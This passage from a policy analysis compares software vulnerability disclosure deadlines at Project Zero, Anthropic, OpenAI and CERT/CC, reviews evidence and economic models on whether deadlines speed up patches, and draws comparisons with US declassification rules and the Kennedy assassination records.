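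Willis expected to shorten the disclosure periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed at 90 and 30. Willis (2025) kept both periods and added a public notice that a flaw exists, issued soon after each report.

Project Zero's current rule dates from 13 November 2026. Under this rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero publishes a vulnerability X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X is now 90, and Project Zero plans to reduce it to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

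If a vendor fixes a flaw 47 days after the report, Project Zero now publishes the details on day 90, as in the example in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Under "90 + 30", it would have published them on day 77. The table also covers the two shorter periods and a vendor that needs 100 days to fix the flaw.

| Rule | Vendor fixes the flaw on day 47 | Vendor fixes the flaw on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
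| 90 + 30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77, 30 days after the fix | Day 120 with a grace period, day 90 without one |
| Full 90 (now) | Day 90, 43 days after the fix | Day 90, 10 days before the fix |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60, 13 days after the fix | Day 60, 40 days before the fix |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30, 17 days before the fix | Day 30, 70 days before the fix |

Under the old rule, if a vendor met the deadline, its users got 30 days to install the patch, whether the vendor had taken 10 days or 89 to release it. Now users get an extra day for each day sooner the vendor releases the patch.

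Willis tested the same incentive in 2020, and it did not noticeably speed up patches. But the shrinking deadline and the pressure from AI are new.

### Why Project Zero dropped the extra month

Silvanovich argues that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Attackers with language models find and exploit flaws faster. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw during the embargo, has also become more likely. An embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw, so each day of it protects them less as rediscovery becomes more likely.

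Two groups can easily find the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent case in which the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently and reported it, which an attacker would not have done.

A patch can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the vendor repaired. Silvanovich writes that attackers now do this so quickly that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay between a patch and an attack. If so, waiting another 30 days to publish the details mostly keeps them from defenders, who seldom have the resources to analyze every patch. The wait may also mislead users into thinking the flaw is still secret.

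This argument doesn't fit the current version of the new rule very well. When a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, "Full 90" withholds the details for 13 days longer than "90 + 30" did, even though attackers can already get a good clue from the patch. The vendor can ask Project Zero to publish sooner, and the problem shrinks as X falls. For now, though, the main benefit of a fixed date seems to be administrative. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one, and a fixed date lets both sides automate the process.

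### What vendors objected to

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports before it changed the rule. They worried most that shortening the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones that came without a deadline. Some vendors might also decide that they could never meet the new limit and stop trying.

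Silvanovich's answer is the gradual schedule, which is meant to be challenging but realistic. It is a sensible reply to worries about a sudden cut and about vendors giving up. It does less about distorted priorities, since vendors will still tend to fix flaws with a publication date first. Project Zero had earlier acknowledged that some vendors did put its reports first, and hoped that more researchers would adopt deadlines so that vendors would have to go back to ranking flaws by their impact.

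Project Zero used to have a stronger reply to the objection that publishing unfixed flaws is dangerous. In answers last updated in July 2025, it argued that the few flaws it published before a fix made little difference to attackers, because turning a typical report into a working attack took considerable skill and money, and anyone who could do it could usually find another flaw instead.

Language models weaken that reply. If they have made attacks quicker to build, a flaw published without a fix is more dangerous than it was in 2025. But quicker attacks are also the reason for a shorter embargo, so the right value of X depends on which effect is larger. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, which is why Project Zero did not go straight to 30 days.

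### Deciding whether a flaw is fixed

When a disclosure rule depends on a fix, someone has to decide whether the fix is good enough. Before 2020, individual Project Zero researchers made that decision, and some vendors found the results unpredictable, especially when they dealt with more than one researcher.

A vendor can release an incomplete patch that blocks the exact attack in a report but leaves the underlying mistake in place, so attackers need only a small change to get back in. From 2020, Project Zero added the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report without starting a new deadline, so the vendor could not get another 90 days with a superficial patch. If the original report was already public, the new details became public too.

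It was also unclear when a fix had reached users. An open-source project may publish corrected code before it releases a version that people can install. Project Zero regarded the public code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, because attackers could read it. Other code is neither published nor sent directly to users, so outsiders struggle to check whether the vendor has changed anything. Vendors have also begun to protect users in other ways, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program.

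Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor about a single flaw before they agreed. Under "Full X" it will still track fixes and tell vendors when one fails, but its opinion of the fix no longer affects the publication date. This may be the new rule's most useful feature for AI findings. A developer and an evaluator could argue for months about whether a new safeguard stops a jailbreak or only blocks the wording in the report. With a fixed date, that argument wouldn't delay publication, but if the safeguard doesn't work, the evaluator would be publishing a jailbreak that people could still use.

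### Exceptions

The main exception shortens the embargo to seven days if Project Zero has evidence that attackers are already using a flaw against real people. The reason, according to Google's company-wide policy, is that every extra day of silence lets attackers compromise more devices. A week may be too short to write a patch, but it should be long enough to tell users to switch off a service or restrict access to it.

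Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public or the vendor asks it to. It has abolished the 14-day grace period.

Extensions are much rarer. Project Zero may grant one if publication would probably cause harm on a very wide scale and a delay would help prevent it. By its own count, it has done so five times in 12 years. Its public list of extensions had ten entries as of July 2025, out of 2,103 cases, but these fall into five groups, which is probably why it counts five.

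The longest delay on the list is 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown. These processor design flaws could let one program read another's private data, and fixing them required chip makers and operating system developers to work at the same time. A group of flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems had delays of 136 to 174 days. Four entries concern flaws that attackers were already using. The normal limit for these was seven days, but the actual delays ranged from 23 to 101 days.

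In these hard cases, Project Zero delayed publication but did not abandon it. Because the list is public, vendors and researchers can also see how rarely Project Zero grants extensions. This helps keep the deadline credible, since a vendor that expected an extension would have less reason to hurry.

Project Zero doesn't adjust the deadline for severity. It reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security, and Silvanovich argues that severity changes the damage an attack would do but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. That is a reasonable argument about the risk of waiting, but severity also affects how much harm publishing an unfixed flaw could do. The rule accounts for this only through rare extensions.

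### The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers now find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, as Project Zero does. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. Like Project Zero, Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common. It also says that models can help vendors write fixes faster.

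Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is more flexible than "Full X". A vendor that is making progress may get 14 more days. A serious flaw that takes 47 days to fix would still miss the extended deadline by three days. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before releasing full technical details, much as Project Zero did until November. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the original deadline still applies.

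Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards that many products follow. It also reserves the right to change deadlines in unusual circumstances. It usually accepts the maintainer's opinion of how severe a flaw is, so a maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a serious flaw is only moderate gets 15 more days.

The deadline also runs only from the date of the report, so flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported have no publication date. Anthropic agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This is considerate, since many maintainers are volunteers, but it can leave flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue with no deadline. The new limits exclude flaws that a model has found but no person has reviewed. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops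 to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those.

The policy describes its periods as targets, and Anthropic has let some serious reports run past its existing 90-day limit. Even so, a vendor that receives a reviewed report knows roughly when to expect publication.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline and states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only after the vendor explicitly agrees. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or has not been diligent enough, or if disclosure is essential to protect people. OpenAI decides whether these conditions hold, and the policy does not require it to publish when they do.

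A more recent plan, which OpenAI based on its work on PHP, also gives maintainers a large say. It has five stages for handling flaws found by AI. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

OpenAI's flexible policy can treat an easy repair differently from a hard one, and an unpaid maintainer with hundreds of reports may cooperate more readily without a threat. But a vendor that keeps promising a fix can't tell how long OpenAI will wait, and may reasonably guess that it will be a long time. A flaw could stay unpublished indefinitely without OpenAI breaking its policy.

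| Finder | Normal deadline | More time for the vendor | Flaw that attackers are already using |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Rare exceptions, listed publicly | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Up to 14 days if a fix is in progress, longer for hard cases | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
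| OpenAI | None | No stated limit | May publish without consent, at no set time |

### Who has the power to publish

None of these policies lets a vendor stop publication by withholding approval. OpenAI chooses to seek consent but can publish without it. A vendor can dispute the date or complain afterwards, as Microsoft did.

Project Zero can be strict partly because it doesn't need much from vendors. It can study a great deal of software that anyone can buy or download. Evaluators of unreleased AI models depend on the developer for access. A 90-day deadline in their contracts would achieve little if the developer could still veto publication, so the developer would have to agree, before testing begins, that the evaluator may publish on day 90 without further approval.

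Anthropic's disclosure deadlines cover flaws it finds in other people's software, but generally not flaws that outsiders report in its own products. A maintainer who receives a serious report from Anthropic in January 2027 will normally have 30 days, while a researcher who gives Anthropic a biological jailbreak under its bounty terms must wait for the company's consent, and the company has no deadline for deciding.

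A finder's freedom to publish also depends on the law. Schneier describes how, in 2001, the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details because he feared prosecution under an American copyright law that restricts publishing ways around copy protection. Intel dismissed the attack as theoretical, and its customers had no published evidence to check that claim against. A disclosure deadline would not have helped them, because Ferguson could not safely publish on any date.

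## Whether disclosure deadlines speed up fixes, and how long the delay should be

Vendors fix most of the flaws reported to them under a disclosure deadline before it expires. It is harder to show that the deadline is the reason, because finders choose which flaws to look for and which vendors to report them to. Even if deadlines speed up fixes, a shorter one isn't always better, since more vendors will miss it.

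### Project Zero's record

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 flaws before users could get a patch. This looks like a large improvement, since its researchers had waited more than six months for many fixes before they adopted deadlines, but deadlines may not explain all of it because other things changed over the same years. For example, Google's Chrome browser moved from a six-week release cycle to a four-week one, which gets patches to users faster with or without a deadline.

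Project Zero also compared reports about a single product over seven years and found that the vendor's responses became 40% faster. A change of product can't explain this, but other improvements during those years could, and Project Zero chose the example.

The timing of fixes around the deadline is more informative. From February 2015, when the 14-day grace period began, to July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 during the next 14 days. If they had kept fixing the same share of open flaws each day as they averaged over the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about 75 in those two weeks. Some of this burst would have happened without a deadline, because a team that has worked on a patch for three months is probably close to finishing. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if vendors were working to the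 deadline.

Some early figures are weaker evidence than they look. In February 2015, Google reported that vendors had fixed 95% of 73 flaws within 90 days, but it counted only flaws that Project Zero had both filed and seen fixed since 1 October 2014. A flaw filed in December could not yet have missed a 90-day deadline, so the method left out many possible failures.

Schoen (2022) examined 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Of the 346 fixed flaws in the main comparison, vendors fixed 84% within 90 days, 10% during the grace period and 5% later. Including eight more flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed brings the late share to about 7%. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days to 52.

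| Vendor | Average days to fix, 2019 reports | 2020 reports | 2021 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| All | 67 | 54 | 52 |

The dozens of vendors grouped as "others" improved the most, but Schoen warns that this may reflect a change in which products the team studied. Without that group, and with each remaining vendor's share of the reports held at its 2019 level, the average time to fix falls from about 68 days to 62. That gain is modest and based on few reports, with only five for Linux in 2021.

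The deadline was 90 days throughout, so the trend can't show how vendors would have behaved without one. The largest drop came in 2020, during the "Full 90" trial, but Willis saw no significant change in patching speed from it.

Schoen suspects that vendors handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, partly because of the threat of publication. If so, deadlines change vendors' behaviour, but users benefit less than one would infer from Project Zero's figures, because those figures would not include any other flaws that vendors put off fixing.

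Better evidence may come when Anthropic shortens its deadlines on 1 January 2027. If it doesn't change what it reports around that date, comparing the flaws it reports just before and just after would be fairly close to an experiment. Randomly assigning deadlines of different lengths would be better still, and Anthropic sends enough reports to do this.

### What publication does to patching

A deadline is a threat to publish. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured what vendors do once the details are public. They compared the release of patches for disclosed and undisclosed flaws, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq mailing list.

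Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so. Suppose a secret flaw has a 1% chance of being patched each day, so the average wait is 100 days. Disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait to about 40 days.

That is a large effect. The statistical model controlled for differences such as how severe a flaw was and whether the software was open source, but it couldn't control for everything. Researchers may publish because a vendor has been slow, which would overrepresent slow vendors among the disclosed flaws and make the estimate too low. Or they may publish flaws that look easy to fix, which would make the estimate too high.

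The result depends heavily on these adjustments. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots the raw data that Arora and colleagues released for 2001 to 2003, which show vendors taking longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws. The blog explains that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors dealt with those first. It then fits its own model and concludes that private disclosure made patches 35% slower. But a positive coefficient in this kind of model normally means faster patching, so the blog seems to have read its result backwards. The finding by Arora and colleagues deserves more weight than this reanalysis, but it isn't robust enough to assume that vendors always behave this way.

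Their study also measures the effect of publishing a finding, not the effect of setting a deadline. A vendor that hurries after publication might also hurry before a deadline to avoid publication, or it might wait to see whether the finder will actually publish.

### A model of the best delay

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner that acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC. The planner decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret by setting T, the day its details become public. The vendor then chooses t, the day it releases a patch.

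In simplified notation, let C(t) be the vendor's cost of having a patch ready by day t. This cost falls as t grows, because rushing is expensive. Let L(t, T) be the customers' expected losses from attacks, and let s be the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. The vendor chooses t to minimise

C(t) + s × L(t, T).

The planner wants to minimise C(t) + L(t, T) but controls only T. Since s is normally less than 1, the vendor tends to patch later than the planner would like.

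Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers who know about a flaw cost customers $1 million a day, and the vendor bears 10% of that. While the flaw is secret, there is a 5% chance that attackers have found it. Another day's delay then costs customers $50,000 on average but costs the vendor only $5,000. With no disclosure deadline, the vendor won't spend $20,000 on overtime to finish a day sooner, even though customers would gain more than the overtime costs.

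After publication, attackers certainly know about the flaw, so each day's delay costs the vendor $100,000 and overtime is worth paying for. The vendor aims to finish by publication day, so the planner can bring the patch forward by choosing an earlier T. Each day saved costs more than the last. The planner should stop moving T earlier when saving another day costs $50,000, because customers gain no more than that from an extra day.

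If the vendor bears only 2% of the losses, publication costs it $20,000 a day, so it starts to miss deadlines once finishing the patch a day sooner would cost more than that. The planner then has to set a later deadline than it would like, because each day between publication and the patch costs customers the full $1 million.

Arora and colleagues reach the same general conclusions. The planner shortens the secret period to hurry the vendor, and sometimes the patch arrives on the day of disclosure. They also find that more time does not always produce a better patch, which weakens a common argument for long embargoes. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can set a shorter period, but this sometimes leaves society worse off because the protected users impose costs on the rest.

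The model assumes the vendor expects the planner to publish and can speed up its fix by spending more. For a jailbreak that helps someone build a chemical weapon, s might be very small, because most victims would not be the developer's customers. A deadline would then motivate the developer mainly through other effects of publication, such as embarrassment or attention from regulators.

### The risk that someone else finds the flaw

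The 5% in that example stands for rediscovery. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of λ times a year. The chance that nobody finds it during an embargo of t years is exp(−λt), so the chance that somebody does is

p = 1 − exp(−λt).

With a 90-day embargo, the risk is 1.5% at λ = 0.06 per year and 39% at an illustrative λ = 2 per year. Cutting the embargo to 30 days reduces the 39% risk to 15%.

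Publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker, which is worse than a 39% chance that someone finds it, so a high λ alone does not justify a short deadline. If a flaw is still unfixed on day 30 and λ = 2, the chance that somebody finds it in the next 60 days is 28%. Waiting is safer unless publication makes the vendor fix the flaw sooner or lets users protect themselves.

The formula can also be used to roughly compare a 30-day deadline with a 90-day one. Suppose vendors given 90 days always finish on the last day, while vendors given 30 days either finish on day 30 or miss the deadline, in which case attackers learn of the flaw before it is fixed. The shorter deadline then reduces the number of flaws that somebody else learns about before they are fixed only if the share of vendors that finish within 30 days is above exp(−λ × 60/365).

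| Rate of rediscovery (λ a year) | Risk in 30 days | Risk in 90 days | Share of 30-day deadlines that vendors must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 99% |
| 2 | 15% | 39% | 72% |
| 12 (once a month, illustrative) | 63% | 95% | 14% |

This leaves out how long each flaw stays exposed and how much damage attackers do. It also counts every rediscovery as bad, although the second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw. If only a fifth of the finders at λ = 2 were hostile, the relevant rate would be 0.4 and vendors would have to meet about 94% of their 30-day deadlines. But the table shows that fewer missed deadlines are tolerable as the rate of rediscovery falls, and almost none are when the rate is low.

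The low rate of 0.06 is close to an estimate by Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND. They studied more than 200 zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor, and estimated that somebody else had about a 5.7% chance per year of finding the same one. The true rate may have been higher, because public records would not show a second finder who kept quiet. An average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*.

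*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate than RAND did. The rate was 12.7% across the whole dataset, 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. An earlier version of the paper had reported that 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws were rediscovered within a year, according to the security news site Naked Security. RAND studied flaws that private actors had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular open-source software that many researchers were examining at once.

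The percentages from Herr and colleagues aren't annual rates, so they can't go straight into the formula. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscovery happened in the first month. If that share applies to each product, somebody rediscovered at least 6.5% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws within a month. Those figures correspond to a λ of about 0.8 for Chrome and 1.7 for Android during that month. The illustrative rate of 2 isn't outlandish, since Android flaws came close to it in their first month, well before language models could find vulnerabilities.

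This early burst also means that λ is not constant. Some flaws are easy to find, and several people find them at about the same time, while others stay hidden for years. Even a 30-day embargo therefore covers the period when rediscovery is most likely. If 60% of rediscovery happens in the first month, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 can avoid at most 40% of it. The constant-rate formula gives a larger reduction, about 61% at λ = 2.

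AI has probably raised the rate since then. Anthropic handles enough reports to notice the rise it describes, and the rise is plausible because anyone with a similar model could find the same flaws. But neither Anthropic nor Silvanovich gives a number, and the right embargo length depends heavily on whether λ has risen from 0.06 to 0.2 or to 5. Anthropic could help by publishing how many of its reports turn out to be duplicates, and how soon.

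### Whether finders keep their own deadlines

The model assumes a planner that always publishes on time, and Project Zero has come close to this. From February 2015 to July 2025 it published 60 unpatched flaws and rarely granted long extensions, so vendors had good reason to take its deadlines seriously.

Anthropic has been less strict. On 16 November 2026 it said that it still had not disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws after its 90-day deadline had passed. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports. For example, a flaw reported on 1 August was due for publication on 30 October. If Anthropic sent the new notice on 16 November, it would publish the flaw on 16 December, 137 days after the report. Zorz points out that the overdue flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt.

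Anthropic had a decent reason to hesitate, because publishing a serious flaw in software that volunteers maintain could hurt many users. Its policy also called the periods targets, and Anthropic announced the lapse itself and set a new date. But it did not say how many flaws were overdue, and maintainers who saw the old date pass quietly may reasonably wonder whether the new 30-day limit will be firmer.

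Anthropic depends little on open-source maintainers. An evaluator that relies on a developer for access would find it even harder to enforce a deadline. If it has to decide whether to publish when the deadline arrives, it will be tempted to allow another month. A contract that makes publication automatic would be more credible.

### When fixing capacity is the limit

Anthropic's public dashboard suggests why some deadlines slipped. On 2 November 2026, it showed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, or about 12% of those reported.

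Maintainers may have missed fewer than 88% of their deadlines, because some reports were recent and some flaws may have been fixed without Anthropic learning of it. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports directly, without review by an outside security firm, and some of those may describe flaws that don't exist. But maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of the reports, so unread email isn't the main reason for the low number of patches.

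Confirmed flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported. Of the 37,966 candidate findings that Anthropic's models had produced, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. The gap of about 4,100 somewhat overstates the queue, because other people had already reported some of the confirmed flaws. An attacker with a good model might find the unreported flaws in the meantime.

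A deadline can change what maintainers work on, but it doesn't give them more time to work. Suppose a project can fix four flaws a month and receives ten reports in one batch. With a 90-day deadline, the maintainers finish in time. With 30 days, six flaws become public before they are fixed. If ten new reports arrive every month, the longer deadline helps only at first. Eventually about six flaws a month will reach their deadline unfixed with either deadline, because the project still fixes only four.

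In that situation, the finder can do more good by sending reports more slowly or helping with the repairs than by changing the deadline. Anthropic already includes a patch or other mitigation with its reports where it can. This should help, but writing a patch often takes less time than releasing it. In the browser data that Schoen collected, Chrome's developers published a patch an average of 5 days after the report, then took another 25 days to release it to users. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's browser, the averages were 12 and 61 days. Even if a model had written every patch instantly, WebKit's users would still have waited about two months unless Apple also changed how it released updates.

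A deadline is more likely to work when spending more would bring a fix sooner. Frontier AI developers have far more money and staff than most open-source projects, and they can move engineers from other work to fix a serious jailbreak. A short deadline is therefore easier to defend for them than for volunteers, provided that they know how to fix the problem. More engineers might not quickly produce a safeguard against a whole class of jailbreaks, and if they couldn't, the deadline would pass while the hazard remained.

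## What declassification and clinical trial rules show about forced release

AI developers often decide whether to release a finding, and they may benefit from withholding it. Government agencies and clinical trial sponsors are often in the same position, and the United States sets deadlines for both. Agencies must eventually declassify most of their secrets, and sponsors must usually report a trial's results within a year, even if the results are disappointing. Both rules have led to the release of a lot of information, though much of it came late.

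### How the US classification order limits secrecy

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most national security secrets, although a separate law covers nuclear weapons information. The order was still in force on 3 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which supervises the classification system, published the current list of exemptions from it. National Security Council staff began talks on overhauling the rules in 2022, but these had produced no new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

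On paper, nearly every classified document is under embargo from its first day, because the official who classifies it must decide then when the secrecy will end. The official can choose a date or an event, such as the end of a military operation. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the limit is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The only exceptions to these limits are information that would identify a human source and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

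The Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34% of them, including wrong classification durations. It also examined nine of the guides that tell staff how to classify particular kinds of information, and one did not properly specify dates or events for declassification.

On 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, the order automatically declassifies any records of permanent historical value that are still classified, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A memo from March 2004 would lose its protection at the end of 2029.

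To keep a record secret for longer, an agency has to act. It must show that release would clearly and demonstrably cause one of nine kinds of harm:

- exposing intelligence sources or methods
- helping someone make weapons of mass destruction
- weakening American codes
- weakening advanced weapons technology
- revealing active war plans
- seriously damaging foreign relations
- endangering the president or other protected people
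- revealing current weaknesses in security systems or emergency plans
- breaking a law or treaty

An agency that wants to keep information secret past the declassification deadline must request an exemption at least a year in advance. It must describe the information, explain the danger of releasing it, and propose a new release date or an event that would trigger release and that others can verify. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can refuse the exemption or set an earlier date. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the national security adviser's staff. An agency head who disagrees with the panel can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret during the appeal.

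Most exempt records reach another automatic deadline at 50 years, and another at 75 if an agency wins a further exemption. The panel must formally approve any secrecy beyond 75 years. ISOO's August notice lists 32 agencies and parts of agencies that may exempt some information at 25 years. Of these, 28 have further exemptions at 50 years, besides those for human sources and weapons designs, and seven have them at 75. One of the seven is the US Mint, which may exempt information about weaknesses in its security. The panel gives fewer permissions as records age, but these counts don't measure how many pages each permission covers.

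The order also prohibits officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. The order also encourages employees with access to challenge bad decisions without fear of retaliation.

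This ban is useful but hard to enforce, because an agency, like an AI developer, can cite a real danger in a passage that is also embarrassing. Few people with access to the text take a dispute to the panel. In fiscal 2024 it received one challenge from an authorised holder, at the National Security Agency (NSA). The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were classified.

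### Why declassification takes longer than 25 years

President Clinton's 1995 order scheduled the first automatic declassification for April 2000. Later orders postponed it, and the rule first took effect on 31 December 2006 (ISOO, 2008), more than six years after the original date.

Agencies also review many records before the deadline to find exempt information, so how much is released depends on what their reviewers decide to withhold. In fiscal 2016 they reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43%, according to the National Archives. The next year they declassified 55% of 83.8 million pages, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The 2016 total, at least, includes other review programmes, so these percentages aren't exemption rates for the 25-year rule alone. ISOO stopped publishing the page counts in its next report,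 so it is difficult to say whether agencies have become more open since.

The best figures on the declassification backlog are old. President Obama gave the new National Declassification Center until December 2013 to process about 400 million pages of historical records. After 18 months it had finished less than 5%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. It had declassified 92% of the 18 million pages it had reviewed by then, which suggests that many of the records still awaiting review no longer needed protection. By mid-2013, the center had assessed a backlog of 357 million pages but fully processed only 118 million, about a third, according to *New From NARA* (Price, 2013).

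Release can be delayed when a document contains several agencies' secrets, because each agency with an approved exemption may get to review its own part. The order limits this delay by automatically declassifying an agency's part if the agency does not answer the center within a year. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* blames referrals for stalling releases for decades. The Archives holds the records but generally has to ask the agencies that created them, and those agencies may refer parts to others.

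Declassification does not always make a document public. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* says that newly declassified records may need another review under the Freedom of Information Act for other kinds of sensitive information.

Anyone who wants a particular document sooner can ask the agency to review it. If the agency refuses and then rejects an internal appeal, they can go to the appeals panel. The panel often overrules agencies. It released more information in 75% of the 2,407 documents it had considered since 1996, according to an older count by the National Archives, and in 26 of 33 in fiscal 2024. These figures suggest that agencies withhold a good deal that other officials, looking at the same text, would release. The rate can't be applied to all secrets, because people presumably appeal when they think an agency has been too cautious.

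The panel's weakness is that it works slowly. In fiscal 2024 it received 34 new appeals, decided 14, and closed another 44 that were ineligible or withdrawn. About 1,200 were waiting. At that rate, the queue would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear. One of the 14 decisions fully released documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. Judging by its case number, that appeal had been waiting since 2014. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) confirms that most cases take many years and recommends penalties for agencies that are slow to hand over records.

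The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted its records released as fully as possible, but they are now in the same queue. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, used its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) to ask for priority treatment of seventeen interview records and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the president before the attacks. On the board's blog, brogers (2026) wrote in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* that the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney was released in November 2022, but those with five other officials, including the former CIA director George Tenet, had not been. The board, which can only recommend release, wrote to the president in 2021 and again in June 2026.

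These records may all still be within the automatic deadline, since one from 2004 would not reach it until the end of 2029. But the order directs officials to choose the earliest suitable date, with 25 years as the limit. For records this important, officials seem to use the limit as the default.

### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress set a stricter rule for one subject in the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992. The act required agencies to send their records about the assassination to the National Archives. It also created an independent five-member Assassination Records Review Board, which could order release over an agency's objections, and only the president could overrule it. Any records the board let agencies withhold had to be released in full within 25 years, by 26 October 2017, unless the president certified that release would cause an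 identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest.

The board did most of its work long before the deadline. By the time it closed in 1998, it had voted on more than 27,000 records, and agencies had agreed to release over 33,000 others without a vote. By 2017, according to the National Archives, 88% of the collection was fully open, 11% was open with redactions and about 1% was entirely secret.

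The final deadline applied to this remainder, and two presidents repeatedly extended it.

| Deadline | What the president did | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | Trump released 2,891 records and gave agencies more time for the rest | 26 April 2018 |
| 26 April 2018 | Trump released about 19,000 records, many with redactions | 26 October 2021 |
| 26 October 2021 | Biden postponed release, citing delays from the pandemic | 15 December 2022, with a partial release a year earlier |
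| 15 December 2022 | Biden released about 13,000 records and allowed more time for others | 30 June 2023 |
| 30 June 2023 | Biden certified the remaining redactions | No single date; release would follow specified events |

Agencies had known about the 2017 deadline for 25 years, so surprise is a weak excuse for the first extension. Some of the remaining passages may well have deserved protection, such as any that named a living informant. But the president's public memoranda gave the same few general reasons for thousands of records, so historians could not tell which passages might endanger someone and which might only annoy a foreign government.

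The 2023 decision replaced a fixed deadline with plans under which agencies would release information when certain events occurred, such as the death of a person named in it. This makes sense for a source who needs protection for life, but it left the public without a date by which every redaction would end.

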